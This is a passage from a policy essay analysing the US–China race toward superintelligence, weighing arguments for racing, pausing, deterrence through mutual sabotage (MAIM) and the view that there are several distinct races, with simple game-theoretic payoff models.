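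Amodei makes a larger request, for a slowdown that he hopes will gain "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability. Most of the experts Axios consulted in July 2025 put the American lead at a couple of years at most, and perhaps only months. A slowdown of that length could use up the whole lead unless China also slowed down or the export controls held China back. Amodei accepts that the size of the lead limits how far democracies can slow down by themselves, and he wants coordination with China later.

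Bessent's position in November 2026 shows that someone can want to win the race and still support some agreements. He said American laboratories had to stay ahead because this was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were using in cyberattacks. In the same interview he praised Trump and Xi for agreeing that humans should be involved in any major military action by "SI", the administration's term for AI in general. He saw no conflict between the two positions, since requiring human involvement in military action does not slow research.

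### The case from Beijing

Chinese officials talk in public about weakness and dependence, and seldom about a race to superintelligence. The lesson Chinese leaders have long drawn from the Opium Wars and the Japanese invasion is that a backward country gets beaten, and they apply it to technology. In its AI plan of July 2017, the State Council (China's cabinet) called AI a new focus of international competition and admitted that China lagged in core algorithms and high-end chips. In May 2018, weeks after Washington had cut the telecoms company ZTE off from American components, Xi told a gathering of scientists that China could not get key technologies by asking, buying or begging for them. In its defence white paper of July 2019, the government wrote that China's forces still lagged far behind the world's leading militaries, that a new kind of war based on AI was approaching, and that a widening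 technological gap put the country's security at risk.

These premises are close to the American ones, with the two countries swapped. If the leader in AI can dictate terms, China has as much reason as the United States to refuse second place. In his foreword to the action plan, which Chinese strategists can also read, Trump calls for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance".

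China's own plan for AI governance, also from July 2025, is more diplomatic. Just Security observes that it does not mention the United States or any other country. But the plan calls for "respect for national sovereignty" and rules that do not discriminate, according to PYMNTS's *US and China Chart Diverging Paths in Global AI Action Plans*. These provisions amount to a refusal to let one country set the terms. The Global Times, a newspaper under Communist Party control, was blunter. It described Amodei's proposal to slow down as an attempt to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony" and shut China out of AI governance, in a passage quoted in Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*.

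Public statements of this kind do not reveal what the leadership intends, but Chinese purchases are consistent with them. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few of Nvidia's H200s, the best chips they can buy under licence, because China was trying to build its own. A government that feared dependence would accept worse chips for a while, whereas one that only wanted a frontier model as soon as possible would probably encourage companies to buy all the H200s they could.

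The Chinese case is good evidence for the American claim that China will not stop. It also weakens the bargain that Aschenbrenner wants to offer at the end. Beijing would have to accept permanent inferiority in exchange for a promise of non-interference that the United States could by then break at little risk.

### Provocation and the missing finishing line

Some critics say that declaring a race helps to create one. *Against Aschenbrenner*, a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that Aschenbrenner's essay makes the dangerous world it describes more likely. It draws on the political scientist Nathan Sears, who argued that twentieth-century states failed to remove threats to all humanity because they put national security ahead of humanity as a whole. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, accepts that America cannot simply stop while China continues, but asks how China would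 react if America gained an overwhelming advantage.

Defenders of the race can reply that China sought to lead in AI without American provocation. Its 2017 plan to lead the world in AI came five years before the American chip controls and eight years before "Winning the Race". Aschenbrenner argues that nobody can hide trillion-dollar computing clusters or companies worth ten trillion dollars, so Beijing will draw its own conclusions whatever Washington says.

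This reply is good for AI in general but weaker for superintelligence. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* judged in 2026 that China did not yet appear bent on racing to it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 of what would happen "once the CCP wakes up to AGI", which suggests he thought it had not yet done so. Five months later an official American commission publicly called for a Manhattan Project to reach AGI first. Quieter language would not have removed the danger, because a lead that might become decisive is frightening even if nobody advertises it. Aschenbrenner expects each side to have a strong incentive to disable the other's data centres before the other gains a permanent lead.

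Other critics ask where the race ends. Axios points out that building an atomic bomb before Hitler or putting a man on the moon was a goal anyone could understand, whereas no two AI companies agree on what counts as smarter than people. The commission did define AGI, but its definition contains two thresholds that might be years apart. It describes AGI as "as good as or better than" humans in all cognitive domains, and then says it would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. For Aschenbrenner, the race is over when China can see that it will lose, which depends on what Chinese leaders believe as well as on what American AI can do.

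One possible reply is that a country can benefit from being ahead even if the race has no finishing line. Before 1914 Britain tried for years to keep a navy as large as the next two combined, with no end date. This comparison fits the White House's aim to "achieve and maintain" dominance, though it means paying for the lead indefinitely. It fits less well with the views of Amodei and Aschenbrenner, who want to use the lead to work on safety at some point. They first need answers to the questions Bauschard puts to Amodei about which capabilities the lead should be in, how large it should be, and how long it should last.

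## The case that racing to superintelligence defeats its own purpose

Aschenbrenner and Amodei want the United States to build up a lead and then use part of it for safety work. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke of Convergence Analysis, a research group, and Gideon Futerman of the University of Oxford argue that if superintelligence is as powerful as Aschenbrenner says, racing to it endangers the leader too. They adopt the assumptions of people who want to race and work out what else follows from them, without claiming that superintelligence will probably escape control.

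The first assumption is that superintelligence gives a decisive advantage to the first state that builds it. It would have to defeat nuclear deterrence and increase military power very suddenly, because a gradual increase would give rivals time to catch up or interfere. The second assumption is that governments know this, since otherwise they would have no reason to race, and that they act rationally and care above all about their own survival. Katzke and Futerman do not object to a general American lead in technology, which they think the United States can pursue without racing to superintelligence.

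### Three dangers for the leader

The first danger is war. If China expected American superintelligence to neutralise China's nuclear deterrent, it would have to act before the system was finished. It might judge that cyberattacks, conventional missiles or even a few tactical nuclear weapons could destroy enough data centres and chip factories to end the American lead without provoking full retaliation.

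Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the United States to avoid this risk. China might fail to realise what superintelligence can do, but then it would not be racing and America would not need to race. America might keep the project secret, but its electricity use, building sites, supply chains and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. Or China might hold back because it thought it could win, but then the race would be too close for either side to spend time on safety.

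The last point is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's plan, because a lead long enough to allow a safety pause is also long enough to frighten the rival. Better security doesn't solve this, because the lead shrinks if Chinese spies can steal the models, and China has more reason to attack if they can't. The point about awareness is weaker, since one government may recognize the value of superintelligence before the other. An American president might then race in the hope of finishing before Beijing recognized it too.

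The second danger is loss of control. It would be severe because, under the first assumption, a system that can defeat any army can defeat the army of the state that built it. Rapid progress would also make it more likely. To give a decisive advantage, the system would have to outclass every other frontier model as well as existing armies, so its abilities would probably have to grow very fast, leaving engineers little time to replace methods of control that had stopped working. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) add in *Against racing to AGI* that if racing doubles the speed of progress, researchers have half as long to work with each generation of AI before the next one replaces it. This shows that control is harder after a sudden jump than after a slow climb, but not that it is hard, so someone who expects AI to be obedient can accept the whole argument and still want to race.

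The third danger is to the winner's own political system. Whoever controlled the superintelligence, whether a company, a project leader or part of the security services, would have a decisive advantage over everyone else in the country too. In *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security* (AI Frontiers, 2025), a shorter version of the argument, Katzke and Futerman ask how Congress could oversee an agency with that advantage or how courts could enforce rulings against it. A race increases the danger because the government would build the system quickly and in secret.

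American presidents have controlled nuclear weapons since 1945 without becoming dictators, and a defender of the race might cite this as a precedent. But nobody can police a city with nuclear weapons, and Aschenbrenner himself fears rulers with obedient robot armies. His trust in American institutions assumes that they would still work after the technology had removed the need for soldiers' consent. Still, Katzke and Futerman make a strong claim when they call the destruction of democracy "likely", and they give no probability.

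In this argument, the three dangers are successive barriers, and a winner must get past all of them. A state with an 80 per cent chance of passing each one would have about a 51 per cent chance of passing all three.

### Being overtaken, war and loss of control

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* lists slightly different risks: being overtaken by a rival, triggering a war, and losing control. Being overtaken is a risk because at most one state can win, and it may not be the United States. The paper mentions the danger to democracy at home only briefly, in a reply to Aschenbrenner.

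In this version, war could break out even if superintelligence gave no one a decisive advantage. Military AI leaves less time for decisions in a crisis, and a nuclear state that was losing ground might let machines decide when to launch. The Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war expecting to win. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect nuclear forces even from superintelligence. The paper's reply is that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make a government quick to fire. A reader who doubts that anyone could gain a decisive advantage can therefore still accept most of the case.

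*Triple Risk* is more doubtful than Katzke and Futerman that states would deliberately start a preventive war. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, cyberattacks might not stop a programme, and it is hard to imagine a government bombing a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. On the other hand, the United States risked nuclear war over Cuba in 1962, and a visible intelligence explosion could change minds quickly. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. But players in such a game know from the start what the technology can do, and real governments may not, so the doubts in *Triple Risk* seem more convincing.

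### Would a state rather race alone?

A race that is terrible for everyone can still happen if it is a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does, although both would prefer that neither raced. *The AI race is not a prisoner's dilemma*, a 2026 post that disputes the comparison, quotes Hunter Ash as writing, "We cannot get out of this arms race even if we wanted to."

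Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum illustrate this view with payoffs of 4 for racing alone, 3 each if both states hold back, 2 each if both race, and 0 for holding back alone. To reflect the dangers, they cut the payoff for a mutual race from 2 to 1. Each state still does better by racing, whether the other holds back (4 rather than 3) or races (1 rather than 0). The argument therefore works only if a state prefers mutual restraint to racing alone, and showing that a mutual race is worse than people thought is not enough.

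Katzke and Futerman argue that states face a trust dilemma, in which each wants to do whatever its rival does but both prefer mutual restraint. They assign payoffs of 10 each if both hold back, 1 each if both race, 2 for racing alone, and 0 for holding back alone. With these numbers, a state should hold back if it sees more than a one-in-nine chance that its rival will too. However, Katzke and Futerman chose the payoffs to illustrate the game and did not derive them from anything.

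Another of their examples shows how a state can end up racing anyway. Suppose the United States thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling superintelligence, and that there is a 20 per cent chance China will build it if America does not. Suppose it also considers Chinese dominance as bad as human extinction. Building then carries a 10 per cent risk of disaster and holding back a 20 per cent risk, so America builds. If it put the chance of China building superintelligence below 10 per cent, it would hold back.

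Other analysts also doubt that racing must pay. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for a selfish competitor, however hard the competitors are running. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND study, finds that adding cumulative risks such as misuse and misalignment to a model of the race could create conditions for cooperation. Abraham, Kavner and Moon, in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, also for RAND, built a model that combines both kinds of dilemma, according to Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*

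### A model of two states that race or pause

Roussel and colleagues calculate when a pause serves a state's own interest. Most of them work at KU Leuven in Belgium, and two of the seven also work for the Future of Life Institute, which called in October 2025 for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe. Leonard Dung co-wrote their paper as well as *Against racing to AGI* and *Triple Risk*, so the three are not independent.

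In the model, each of two states either races or pauses. A state can win safely, it can lose safely to its rival, or both can suffer a catastrophe. If the winner raced, there is a 15 per cent chance of catastrophe, and if it paused, there is none. The 15 per cent is a judgement based on surveys in which between 38 and 51 per cent of AI researchers saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic outcome. The rest depends on four variables:

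- The capability gap (Δ) is the leader's advantage in computing power, research and wealth. At zero the two states are level.
- The winner's advantage (W) runs from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the loser gets nothing.
- The cost of uncontrolled superintelligence (C) measures how bad a catastrophe is, on a scale where a safe win is worth 1. Both states pay it, whoever built the system.
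- Technological uncertainty (σ) determines how much the gap matters. When it is low, even a small lead almost guarantees victory.

A safe win is therefore worth 1, a safe loss is worth 1 − W, and a catastrophe is worth −C. If both states make the same choice, the leader wins with probability 1/(1 + e^(−Δ/σ)), and the other state wins otherwise. A state that races while its rival pauses multiplies its odds of winning by e^(0.15/σ).

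Take a state whose rival pauses. Let p be its chance of winning if it also pauses, and r its higher chance if it races. Its expected payoffs are:

- Pause: p + (1 − p)(1 − W)
- Race: r(0.85 − 0.15C) + (1 − r)(1 − W)

The first is at least as large as the second when

0.15 × r × (1 + C) ≥ W × (r − p)

The right-hand side is the benefit of racing, the extra chance of winning multiplied by how much better it is to win than to lose. The left-hand side is the harm, the chance that the state wins and loses control, multiplied by the fall from a safe win to a catastrophe. Solving for C gives the line above which the state should pause:

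C ≥ W(r − p)/(0.15r) − 1

Suppose the states are evenly matched, the loser gets nothing (W = 1) and σ is 0.1. Racing against a rival that pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent, and the line is C = 1.59. A catastrophe must therefore be at least 1.59 times as far below defeat as victory is above it. The table shows one state's expected payoffs for three values of C.

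| Choices | C = 1 | C = 3 | C = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both pause | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| It races, rival pauses | 0.57 | 0.33 | −0.53 |
| It pauses, rival races | 0.06 | −0.19 | −1.04 |
| Both race | 0.28 | −0.03 | −1.08 |

At C = 1, below the line, a state facing a pausing rival gets 0.57 from racing and 0.50 from pausing, so it races. It also races if its rival does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. At C = 3, above the line, racing against a pausing rival yields only 0.33, so the state pauses. But if the rival races, the state does better by racing too, as in Katzke and Futerman's trust dilemma.

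A state should pause regardless of what its rival does only when C exceeds about 8.86, as in the last column. This threshold is so much higher because pausing alone does little for safety. It lowers the chance of catastrophe from 15 to about 12 per cent, since the rival may still win while racing recklessly. It also cuts the state's own chance of winning from 50 to 18 per cent.

Pausing is easier when the prize (W) is smaller or the winner is less predictable (a larger σ). If W falls to 0.7, the threshold for pausing alongside a rival drops from 1.59 to 0.81. If σ doubles to 0.2 instead, the threshold drops to 0.76, because racing then gives less of an advantage.

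The model leaves out the most important result of a real ban, that neither state wins. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but in their equations one state always wins, even when both pause. Their "moratorium" is therefore closer to a careful race, and at W = 1 it still leaves each of two equal states with a 50 per cent chance of total defeat.

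By contrast, a state that broke a ban on building superintelligence would have no competitor, so its expected payoff would be 0.85 − 0.15C. Even if it thought loss of control no worse than defeat (C = 0), it would keep the ban as long as it valued the status quo at more than 0.85. A state that wants only security might well value the status quo at 0.9, but one that wants to dominate others might value it at 0.5 and would then break the ban unless C exceeded 2.3. Katzke and Futerman's argument therefore depends heavily on their assumption that states mainly want to survive. Trump's stated aim of global technological dominance is a reason to doubt that assumption.

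### Leaders who do not believe in the danger

Governments act on the risk they believe in. If a government thought a reckless winner had only a 5 per cent chance of losing control, with racing still bringing the same gain in speed, the line would rise from 1.59 to about 6.8. A leader who expects to gain from superintelligence but doesn't believe in the risk is more dangerous than one who doubts that superintelligence is possible, because the doubter has no reason to race.

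Some officials might accept the risk and race anyway. *Triple Risk* quotes a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that the Cold War attitude "Better dead than Red" could lead officials to tolerate a double-digit chance of losing control. In the model, someone who thinks defeat is as bad as extinction has a C of zero. The physicist Arthur Compton took the opposite view about the danger that the first atomic test might ignite the atmosphere. He said it was better to "accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

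Roussel and colleagues reply that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite a 2023 letter with more than 30,000 signatures that called for a six-month pause; a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 61 per cent of Americans thought AI threatened humanity; the Bletchley Declaration, which 28 countries signed; and President Biden's executive order on AI safety. But Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office in January 2025, and in September 2026 he rejected Amodei's call to slow down. Opinion polls and declarations do not show that any government thinks a catastrophe is bad enough, or likely enough, to give up the lead. The objection therefore holds for now, at least in Washington, but it shows only that a government may race against its own interest, not that racing is wise.

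### A pause in name only

The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, warned that a unilateral moratorium would "hand an enormous advantage to China". It pointed out that Eddie Wu, the head of Alibaba, had announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment.

Katzke and Futerman answer that the agreement does not have to be cheat-proof, because a state needs less certainty about its rival when the race is more dangerous. In the model, for two evenly matched states with W = 1 and σ = 0.1, a state should pause if it thinks there is at least a 79 per cent chance that its rival is really pausing when C is 2. That threshold falls to 48 per cent when C is 3 and 20 per cent when C is 5. Katzke and Futerman also expect the data centres to reveal cheating, though they admit that training spread over many sites could be harder to detect.

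The claim that states could trust each other largely by showing that they are rational is less convincing. At C = 1, a perfectly rational state cheats, because racing against a pausing rival has a payoff of 0.57, compared with 0.50 for keeping its word. Each government therefore needs to know both what its rival is building and how much that rival fears loss of control. The reply works only when both governments fear loss of control enough.

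### The gamble of a losing state

A state that expects to lose has less to give up by taking risks. Suppose the capability gap is 0.2, with W = 1, σ = 0.1 and C = 3. If both states pause, the weaker one has a 12 per cent chance of winning. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises to 38 per cent, and its expected payoff, which includes the risk of catastrophe, rises from 0.12 to 0.15. The leader still does better by pausing, with an expected payoff of 0.45, than by racing too, with 0.30. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion.

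Aschenbrenner is therefore half right about a large lead, which makes the leader more willing to pause but can make its rival less willing. The rival is tempted to race only while it has some chance of winning, because racing would not help it if defeat were certain. Two equal states can both pause at C = 3, but a state this far behind will pause alongside the leader only if C is at least 3.56.

One answer is to make losing less harmful. If the leader shared enough of the benefits to reduce W to 0.7, the weaker state's line would fall to 2.19, and that state would pause at C = 3. This works only if the weaker state believes the leader will keep its promise to share after winning. Aschenbrenner's offer to China has the same weakness.

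A state could also reduce its own losses without relying on a rival's promise. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose that the United States make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter adversaries' AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or restrict its pace. If such defences worked, they would lower W for the state that built them.

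## The case that deterrence will restrain the race

Frelinger and Mueller would make American AI projects harder to attack, whereas *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes keeping every country's projects easy to attack, so that no government dares to rush to build superintelligence. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies AI companies with training data. They proposed the arrangement in March 2025 and called it mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM). The name echoes mutual assured destruction (MAD), the nuclear standoff in which neither superpower could attack the other and expect to survive.

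### How the threat would work

Like Katzke and Futerman, Hendrycks and his co-authors expect that China would try to disable an American project before it produced a decisive advantage. They add that China would also fear the Americans losing control of the system. American leaders can foresee China's response, so they would have good reason not to begin the project.

Oscar Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, breaks the argument into three claims:

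1. China expects to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone has superintelligence.
2. China therefore attacks American AI projects and delays them by at least six months.
3. The United States backs down rather than risk a world war.

Delaney, of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, puts the first claim at about 70 per cent and each of the other two at about 60 per cent, assuming the earlier claims hold. The chance that all three hold is therefore about 25 per cent. The figures are one analyst's judgement, but they show how an argument can be improbable as a whole even if each step is more likely than not.

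The threats escalate in steps. The mildest are things governments already do to each other, such as spying on laboratories and breaking into their networks. The next steps are covert sabotage of training runs, open cyberattacks on data centres and, as a last resort, missile strikes. Attacks on targets unrelated to AI would go further still. A government that escalates slowly gives its rival a chance to back down at each step.

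For this to deter anyone, governments must be able to see and damage each other's projects, recognise when a project has crossed a line, and believe each other's threats. Hendrycks and colleagues propose supporting these conditions with talks, inspections, and data centres in remote places, where an attack would kill fewer people.

### What the nuclear comparison leaves out

Nuclear deterrence depends on second-strike capability, the ability to answer a nuclear attack with a nuclear attack after absorbing the first blow. A country that keeps all its missiles in silos at known locations might lose every one of them in a surprise attack. If it also keeps a few armed submarines hidden at sea, the attacker must expect to lose its own cities in return. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, consider this expectation central to the fact that the United States and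 the Soviet Union never fought a total war. (Whether AI could find the submarines is in dispute.)

MAIM relies on the threat of a first strike. In the RAND essay *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Michael Mazarr writes that this "inverts the true logic" of MAD, which kept the peace because neither side could strike first without suffering retaliation.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a September 2025 reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja accept that MAIM differs from MAD. They call the parallel a teaching aid and compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. They answer the complaint that such attacks are hard to trace by arguing that a saboteur's anonymity doesn't matter much, because the racer loses its project whoever did it. But MAIM then lacks the most reassuring feature of MAD, which is that a government can keep the peace by doing nothing,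 because somebody may have to attack a nuclear power on incomplete evidence.

| Condition | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| A clear line | A missile launch is unmistakable | AI improves a little at a time |
| Visibility | Satellites and radar detect missiles in flight | Data centres are visible, but better algorithms may not be |
| Vulnerability | Cities have no reliable defence | Data centres are exposed now, but developers could disperse or harden them |
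| Belief in the threat | A state under nuclear attack has little left to lose by retaliating | A saboteur strikes first and has a great deal to lose |

### Knowing when to act

Almost all the critics are troubled by the lack of a clear line. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, warn of "salami slicing", in which a country approaches superintelligence in steps too small for any one of them to justify an attack. Hendrycks proposes drawing the line at an "intelligence recursion", the point at which AI systems design their successors without human help. The original strategy treated this recursion as worth deterring but did not precisely define a line. Hendrycks soon gave it as an example of a line in a post on X, and he and Khoja defended it at length in September.

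David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), considers that line too late and too vague. If a recursion ran quickly, rivals would have little time to notice and respond. AI's share of research also rises gradually, and a laboratory that only wants a better programming assistant will move towards the line without meaning to. He would draw it much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres, which outsiders can monitor more easily.

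Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most projections allow months or years between the start of a recursion and superintelligence. They add that a vague line can still deter. American generals have indicated that they would answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure with nuclear weapons. They have never said how destructive it would have to be, and no rival has seemed eager to test the threshold. However, a vague threat gives much less warning to a company that automates its research, which may think it is cutting costs, than to an attacker who shuts down a power grid and knows that this is a hostile act.

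Even a precise line is useless if nobody can tell when a rival has crossed it. In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues that MAIM relies too much on counting chips and data centres, when new algorithms could matter as much. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which cost considerably less to develop than the leading American models. Senior officials from both the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

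Arnold writes that American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake it for a sprint to superintelligence, or they might miss a real sprint. The United States could lose everything if it missed one, so its leaders would be tempted to attack early when in doubt, and Chinese leaders would feel the same temptation. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, the first RAND critique of the scheme. More spying may not calm either side, because an agent who can watch a project can often steal from it too.

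Hendrycks and Khoja say these dangers come from any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. They are partly right, since a frightened government might attack even if nobody had proposed a doctrine for it. But a standing threat to attack gives both sides more reason to hide what they are doing. Hendrycks and colleagues instead expect the threat to give states leverage to demand inspections. Abecassis finds this circular, because a government cannot credibly threaten to punish a violation that it could detect only with the inspections it is trying to obtain. It would have to threaten something else, such as ordinary data centres, and the other side would regard that as blackmail.

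Delaney observes that if AI improves too fast, China may notice too late, and if it improves too slowly, the United States may never gain a decisive advantage, so China would have no reason to attack. MAIM therefore suits a transition that takes months to years.

### Whether sabotage would stop a project

Hendrycks and Khoja make a stronger case about the present. Frontier training data centres are too large and hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories are poorly guarded, as Aschenbrenner also complained, and the best chips depend on a supply chain with a few fragile links.

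But damaging a project is easier than stopping it. Developers save copies of a model during training, so they can return to the last good one after an attack. Stuxnet, the computer worm that wrecked Iranian centrifuges, probably affected only 11 per cent of those it could have reached, according to MIRI. Abecassis had watched war games in which the American and Chinese teams routinely sabotaged each other's AI projects. Both sides slowed down, but he had not yet seen even missile strikes halt development. Mazarr adds that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons.

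The targets may also become harder to hit if data centres are built underground or training is spread over many places, as Wildeford and Delaney mention. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that such protection is expensive and slows a racer down, and that rivals would see it as a sign of hostile intent. A defender of the strategy, commenting under Wildeford and Delaney's article, suggests that a state could threaten to attack any large underground data centre during construction. Treating defence as a provocation has a Cold War precedent. In the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit their missile defences so that each remained vulnerable to the other's missiles. Unlike that treaty, which protected each side's ability to retaliate, a ban on sheltered data centres would protect the ability to strike first.

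Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also warn that if laboratories learned to resist cyberattacks and covert sabotage, only missile threats would remain as a deterrent, a situation they expect to be "dangerously unstable". Laboratories have strong commercial reasons to improve their security, so the scheme could become more dangerous without any government deciding to abandon it.

### Whether the threat would be enough

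A threat to sabotage American data centres can deter Washington only if Washington believes it, and Wildeford and Delaney doubt that it would. They cite the same American policy that Hendrycks and Khoja use to show that vague threats work. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration declared that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. They might also see no need to attack. Karl Mueller, in his paper for Perry World House and RAND, suggests that China could be content to let the Americans go first and copy them.

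Suppose the threat is believable. Rehman and his co-authors argue that it may still fail, because a state that gives up its project loses about as much as one whose project is sabotaged. A simple calculation shows how much this matters. Let V be what a state gains if it reaches superintelligence, S what sabotage costs it beyond the loss of the project, and q the chance that sabotage succeeds. Holding back counts as zero. Racing pays when

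(1 − q) × V > q × S

If S is zero, racing is worthwhile unless sabotage is certain to work. If V is ten times S, sabotage must succeed more than about 91 per cent of the time to deter the racer, and if V equals S, more than half the time.

The objection is weaker if the line is drawn at recursion. A state that stays behind that line can keep its data centres and sell ordinary AI, whereas a state that crosses it may lose them, so S could be large. The objection is stronger against the earlier line that Abecassis prefers. Limits on chips and data centres would be easier to monitor, but states would have to give up much more, which increases the temptation to cheat.

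Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM would be useful even against a state determined to race. Each rung of the escalation ladder would slow that state's project and show that its rivals were serious. If the state still hardened its data centres and refused to negotiate, its intentions would be clear, and its rivals could consider "sober next steps", presumably including war.

A state facing defeat may not be deterred even by the danger to itself. An essay for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes a "suicide region" in which Washington and Beijing both know that AGI is unsafe but are more afraid that the other will get it first. Both would therefore race. States in the model by Roussel and colleagues also race when they fear defeat as much as catastrophe.

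The Lowy argument leaves out sabotage, though. A losing state can attack the leader's project instead of rushing its own, and its threat to attack becomes more believable the more it fears defeat. Desperation therefore strengthens deterrence if the losing state still has a good chance of disabling the project, but weakens it if launching an unsafe system looks like the better option. Hendrycks and Khoja expect that Russia, whose AI programme is weak, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting or stealing the leading models.

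### A prediction or a recommendation

The proposal from Hendrycks and colleagues both predicts how states will behave and recommends what they should do. Wildeford and Delaney could not tell which was intended, and the defender who commented under their article conceded that this "could have been clearer". *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME op-ed that presented the idea to a wider public, predicts that it "will become the default regime" and also says what the United States "must make clear" to its rivals. The CAIS Action Fund, the advocacy arm of Hendrycks's centre, has urged policymakers to put the strategy into action. Hendrycks and Khoja separate the prediction from the recommendation more clearly. They predict that states will threaten sabotage anyway, and recommend agreed lines, gradual escalation and inspections to make those threats less likely to end in war.

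Governments have sabotaged dangerous programmes before. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) cites Allied attacks on Nazi Germany's atomic research, American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme, and American cyberattacks on North Korea's. But Germany was already at war with the Allies, and Iran and North Korea were far weaker than the United States. The closer parallel is the Soviet bomb programme, which the United States left alone even while it had a nuclear monopoly.

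Abecassis asked in April 2025 why export controls were still the only visible threats or sabotage against AI projects. Export controls are weak evidence for MAIM because deterrence requires a threat that the rival can avoid by holding back, and Washington has not offered to lift its chip controls if China stays away from superintelligence. Spying on laboratories is also weak evidence, since intelligence agencies would do it anyway.

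There would be much better evidence for the prediction if a government named a threshold and warned its rival not to cross it, or if a leading state slowed down because it feared an attack. If a country openly automated its AI research and its rivals responded only by speeding up their own, the prediction would have failed. None of this would settle whether the recommendation is wise. Judging that would require knowing whether agreed lines and exposed data centres made leaders less inclined to attack in a crisis, which war games could begin to test.

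In 2026, Mazarr saw neither side behaving as MAIM predicts. American officials assumed they were ahead and could stay there. Most reports suggested that Chinese experts saw the competition as gradual and saw no moment of profound disadvantage approaching. If those reports were right, the first of Delaney's three claims did not yet hold in Beijing, so the absence of Chinese threats is weak evidence of what China would do if that claim did hold.

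## The case that there is no single race

If Chinese experts regard the competition as gradual, as Mazarr reported, then "race" may be the wrong word. Critics of the word argue that the United States and China want different things from AI, that the competition has no finish line, and that companies spread the story of a race because they profit from it. These claims are independent of one another. For example, companies may profit from the story even if it is true, and two countries may want different things from AI and still arm against each other.

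### Different goals

Colin Kahl, the Pentagon's head of policy for part of the Biden administration, argues in *The Myth of the AI Race* (2026) that the United States and China are competing in several areas, and that a lead in one does not bring a lead in the others. The areas are the most capable models, the chips and data centres behind them, influence over the technology and standards that other countries adopt, and the use of AI in robots, factories, vehicles and weapons. American companies might keep the best models and the most advanced services while Chinese companies spread cheaper models abroad and put AI into machines. Kahl thinks this split, which he calls "an asymmetric form of AI bipolarity", is more likely than a decisive victory for either side. *The Algorithms of August* (2018), from the Washington think tank CNAS, had already predicted "many AI arms races" because AI has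 as many uses as the combustion engine.

Chan (2026), a China specialist at the Brookings Institution, told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers want a general-purpose technology that makes the whole economy more productive, and are not trying to achieve AGI. In Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races*, he names efficiency, adoption and physical integration as the races that matter to Chinese developers.

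Efficiency means getting more out of fewer chips. Many Chinese models use only a fraction of their parameters for each piece of text, and Alibaba stores the numbers in its models at lower precision, which can halve the memory they need. Adoption means getting people to build on Chinese models. Developers give away open-weight models and charge for help using them, and Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them. Airbnb's customer service agent relies heavily on Alibaba's Qwen. Physical integration means putting AI into cars, phones, drones and robots. The Chinese company Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots last year.

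China's declared policy mostly supports Chan, who reads both the plan of July 2017 and the "AI Plus" policy of August 2025 as programmes for putting AI into manufacturing, health care, research, education and government, although the 2017 plan's aim of leading the world by 2030 sounds like an entry into a race. In AI Plus, the State Council's headline targets are for AI agents and a new generation of smart devices to reach more than 70 per cent adoption by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030.

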